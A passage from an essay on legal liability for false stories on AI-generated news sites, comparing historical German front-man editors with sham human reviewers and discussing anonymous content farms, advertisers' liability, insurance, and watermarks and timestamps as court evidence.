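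The rule against naming the wrong person should have prevented this. The lawyer Otto Gerland's 1889 article *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs* helps explain why it didn't. On his reading, the law required a newspaper to name as responsible editor someone who had really accepted the liability, even if he had edited nothing. A man who had agreed to go to prison had arguably accepted it. The idea came from a French law of 1828, under which a newspaper's responsible manager could be punished even if he was a front man who couldn't have understood the article.

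Gerland defended the German law and thought that tough rules made editors more attentive, although the law excused an editor who couldn't check an article because of something exceptional, such as a serious illness. He complained that editors often claimed not to have read an article, and that some deliberately left risky ones unread so they could use that excuse. In his account of the law, an editor who printed an article unread because he trusted the correspondent was negligent, and a court might say something similar about an editor who trusts a language model. Germany's highest court even rejected the excuse that the editor didn't understand the language of the article.

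Prison is a much heavier penalty than a fine under the AI Act, yet newspaper publishers could avoid it by paying a substitute. It isn't clear that the threat made them check more. The comparison is limited because many of these prosecutions were political, and the papers had good reasons for wanting to print things that the government considered criminal. Stoeber doesn't say how common paying substitutes was.

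The *Sitzredakteur* also closely resembles the person the news site pays €1,000 a month to click "approve", but modern law makes that person less useful. The EU's exception requires a genuine review as well as a responsible person, so a name alone isn't enough. And the builder can usually sue the company that publishes the site, which can't avoid paying by blaming a freelancer. A fake reviewer therefore does more to help the company avoid the label than to protect it from a lawsuit.

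### Finding somebody to sue

All of this depends on the builder knowing who runs the site. By May 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 AI-generated news sites with little or no human oversight. Many have generic names that suggest an established local paper. Such sites earn money from automated advertising and can be run from anywhere. EU law has required commercial websites to state their owner's name and address since the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, but operators of anonymous content farms ignore the rule.

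The builder can ask a court to order the company that hosts the site, or the one that sells its advertising, to identify its customer. English courts have made such orders since the 1970s, and American plaintiffs can sue an unnamed defendant and then demand the records. But this takes months and costs more than the €5,000 he lost, and it may lead only to a foreign company with a rented mailbox. Such a site therefore pays damages for almost none of the harm it causes.

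A labelling duty works no better than liability against anonymous publishers. An owner who won't state his name won't add a label that drives readers away either, and a regulator can't fine someone it can't identify. This weakens the common argument that labels are needed because some publishers are beyond the reach of lawsuits, since those publishers are generally beyond the reach of labelling rules too.

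The more promising targets are the identifiable companies that content farms depend on. Under the German law of 1874, a newspaper's publisher, printer and distributor could all be punished for negligence over a criminal article, but each could escape by naming someone earlier in the chain, such as the author, whom a German court could reach. A similar law today might make an advertising company liable for a content farm's false stories unless it could name an owner within reach of the courts. Advertising companies would then have a reason to find out whom they pay. But they would also have a reason to drop small, honest sites whose owners they couldn't verify, and people who write anonymously for fear of their government would lose income too.

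Even a publisher that is easy to find may have too little money to be worth suing. In the worked example, the falsehoods do €1.2 million of harm a year. A company with €25,000 and no insurance could pay about 2% of that even if every victim sued and won, far below the 18.75% needed to make checking worthwhile. Its owner could then close the company and start another with the same software, which is easier when the product is machine-written and there are hardly any staff. Under Shavell's theory, rules imposed in advance suit such businesses, but a fine imposed afterwards is no easier to collect than damages. Compulsory insurance would work better, since the insurer could pay victims and would want to see the checking before setting a price, though it would also make starting a small news site more expensive.

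### Using machine-readable marks as evidence

The machine-readable marks that the AI Act requires on language models' output could be of limited help in court. The builder can win without proving that AI wrote the story if he shows that the site published it, that it was false and, in many countries, that the site was careless. A mark may show which company's model produced the text, but to learn which of its thousands of customers generated it, the builder would need a court to order the release of the company's records. China's requirement to keep records of people who ask for unlabelled files would make such a search easier but reduce privacy.

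A mark is more useful against a site that denies using AI, because a regulator first has to prove that the labelling duty applied. But statistical watermarks in text are weak in short passages and may not survive rewriting, so a missing mark proves very little. An intact mark doesn't prove that the review was a sham, because a careful editor who finds no mistakes will publish the draft unchanged.

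Ordinary business records may also show whether anyone checked the articles. At half an hour per article, checking 1,000 articles a month takes 500 hours, the work of about three full-time editors. If the site's policy names one part-time editor, a regulator can work out that she can't have examined them all. Timestamps would help too. If the site's software generated the story about the builder at 14:02 and published it at 14:03, the editor's approval at 14:02 is hard to defend as a review, and the builder's lawyer would want to show those times in court.
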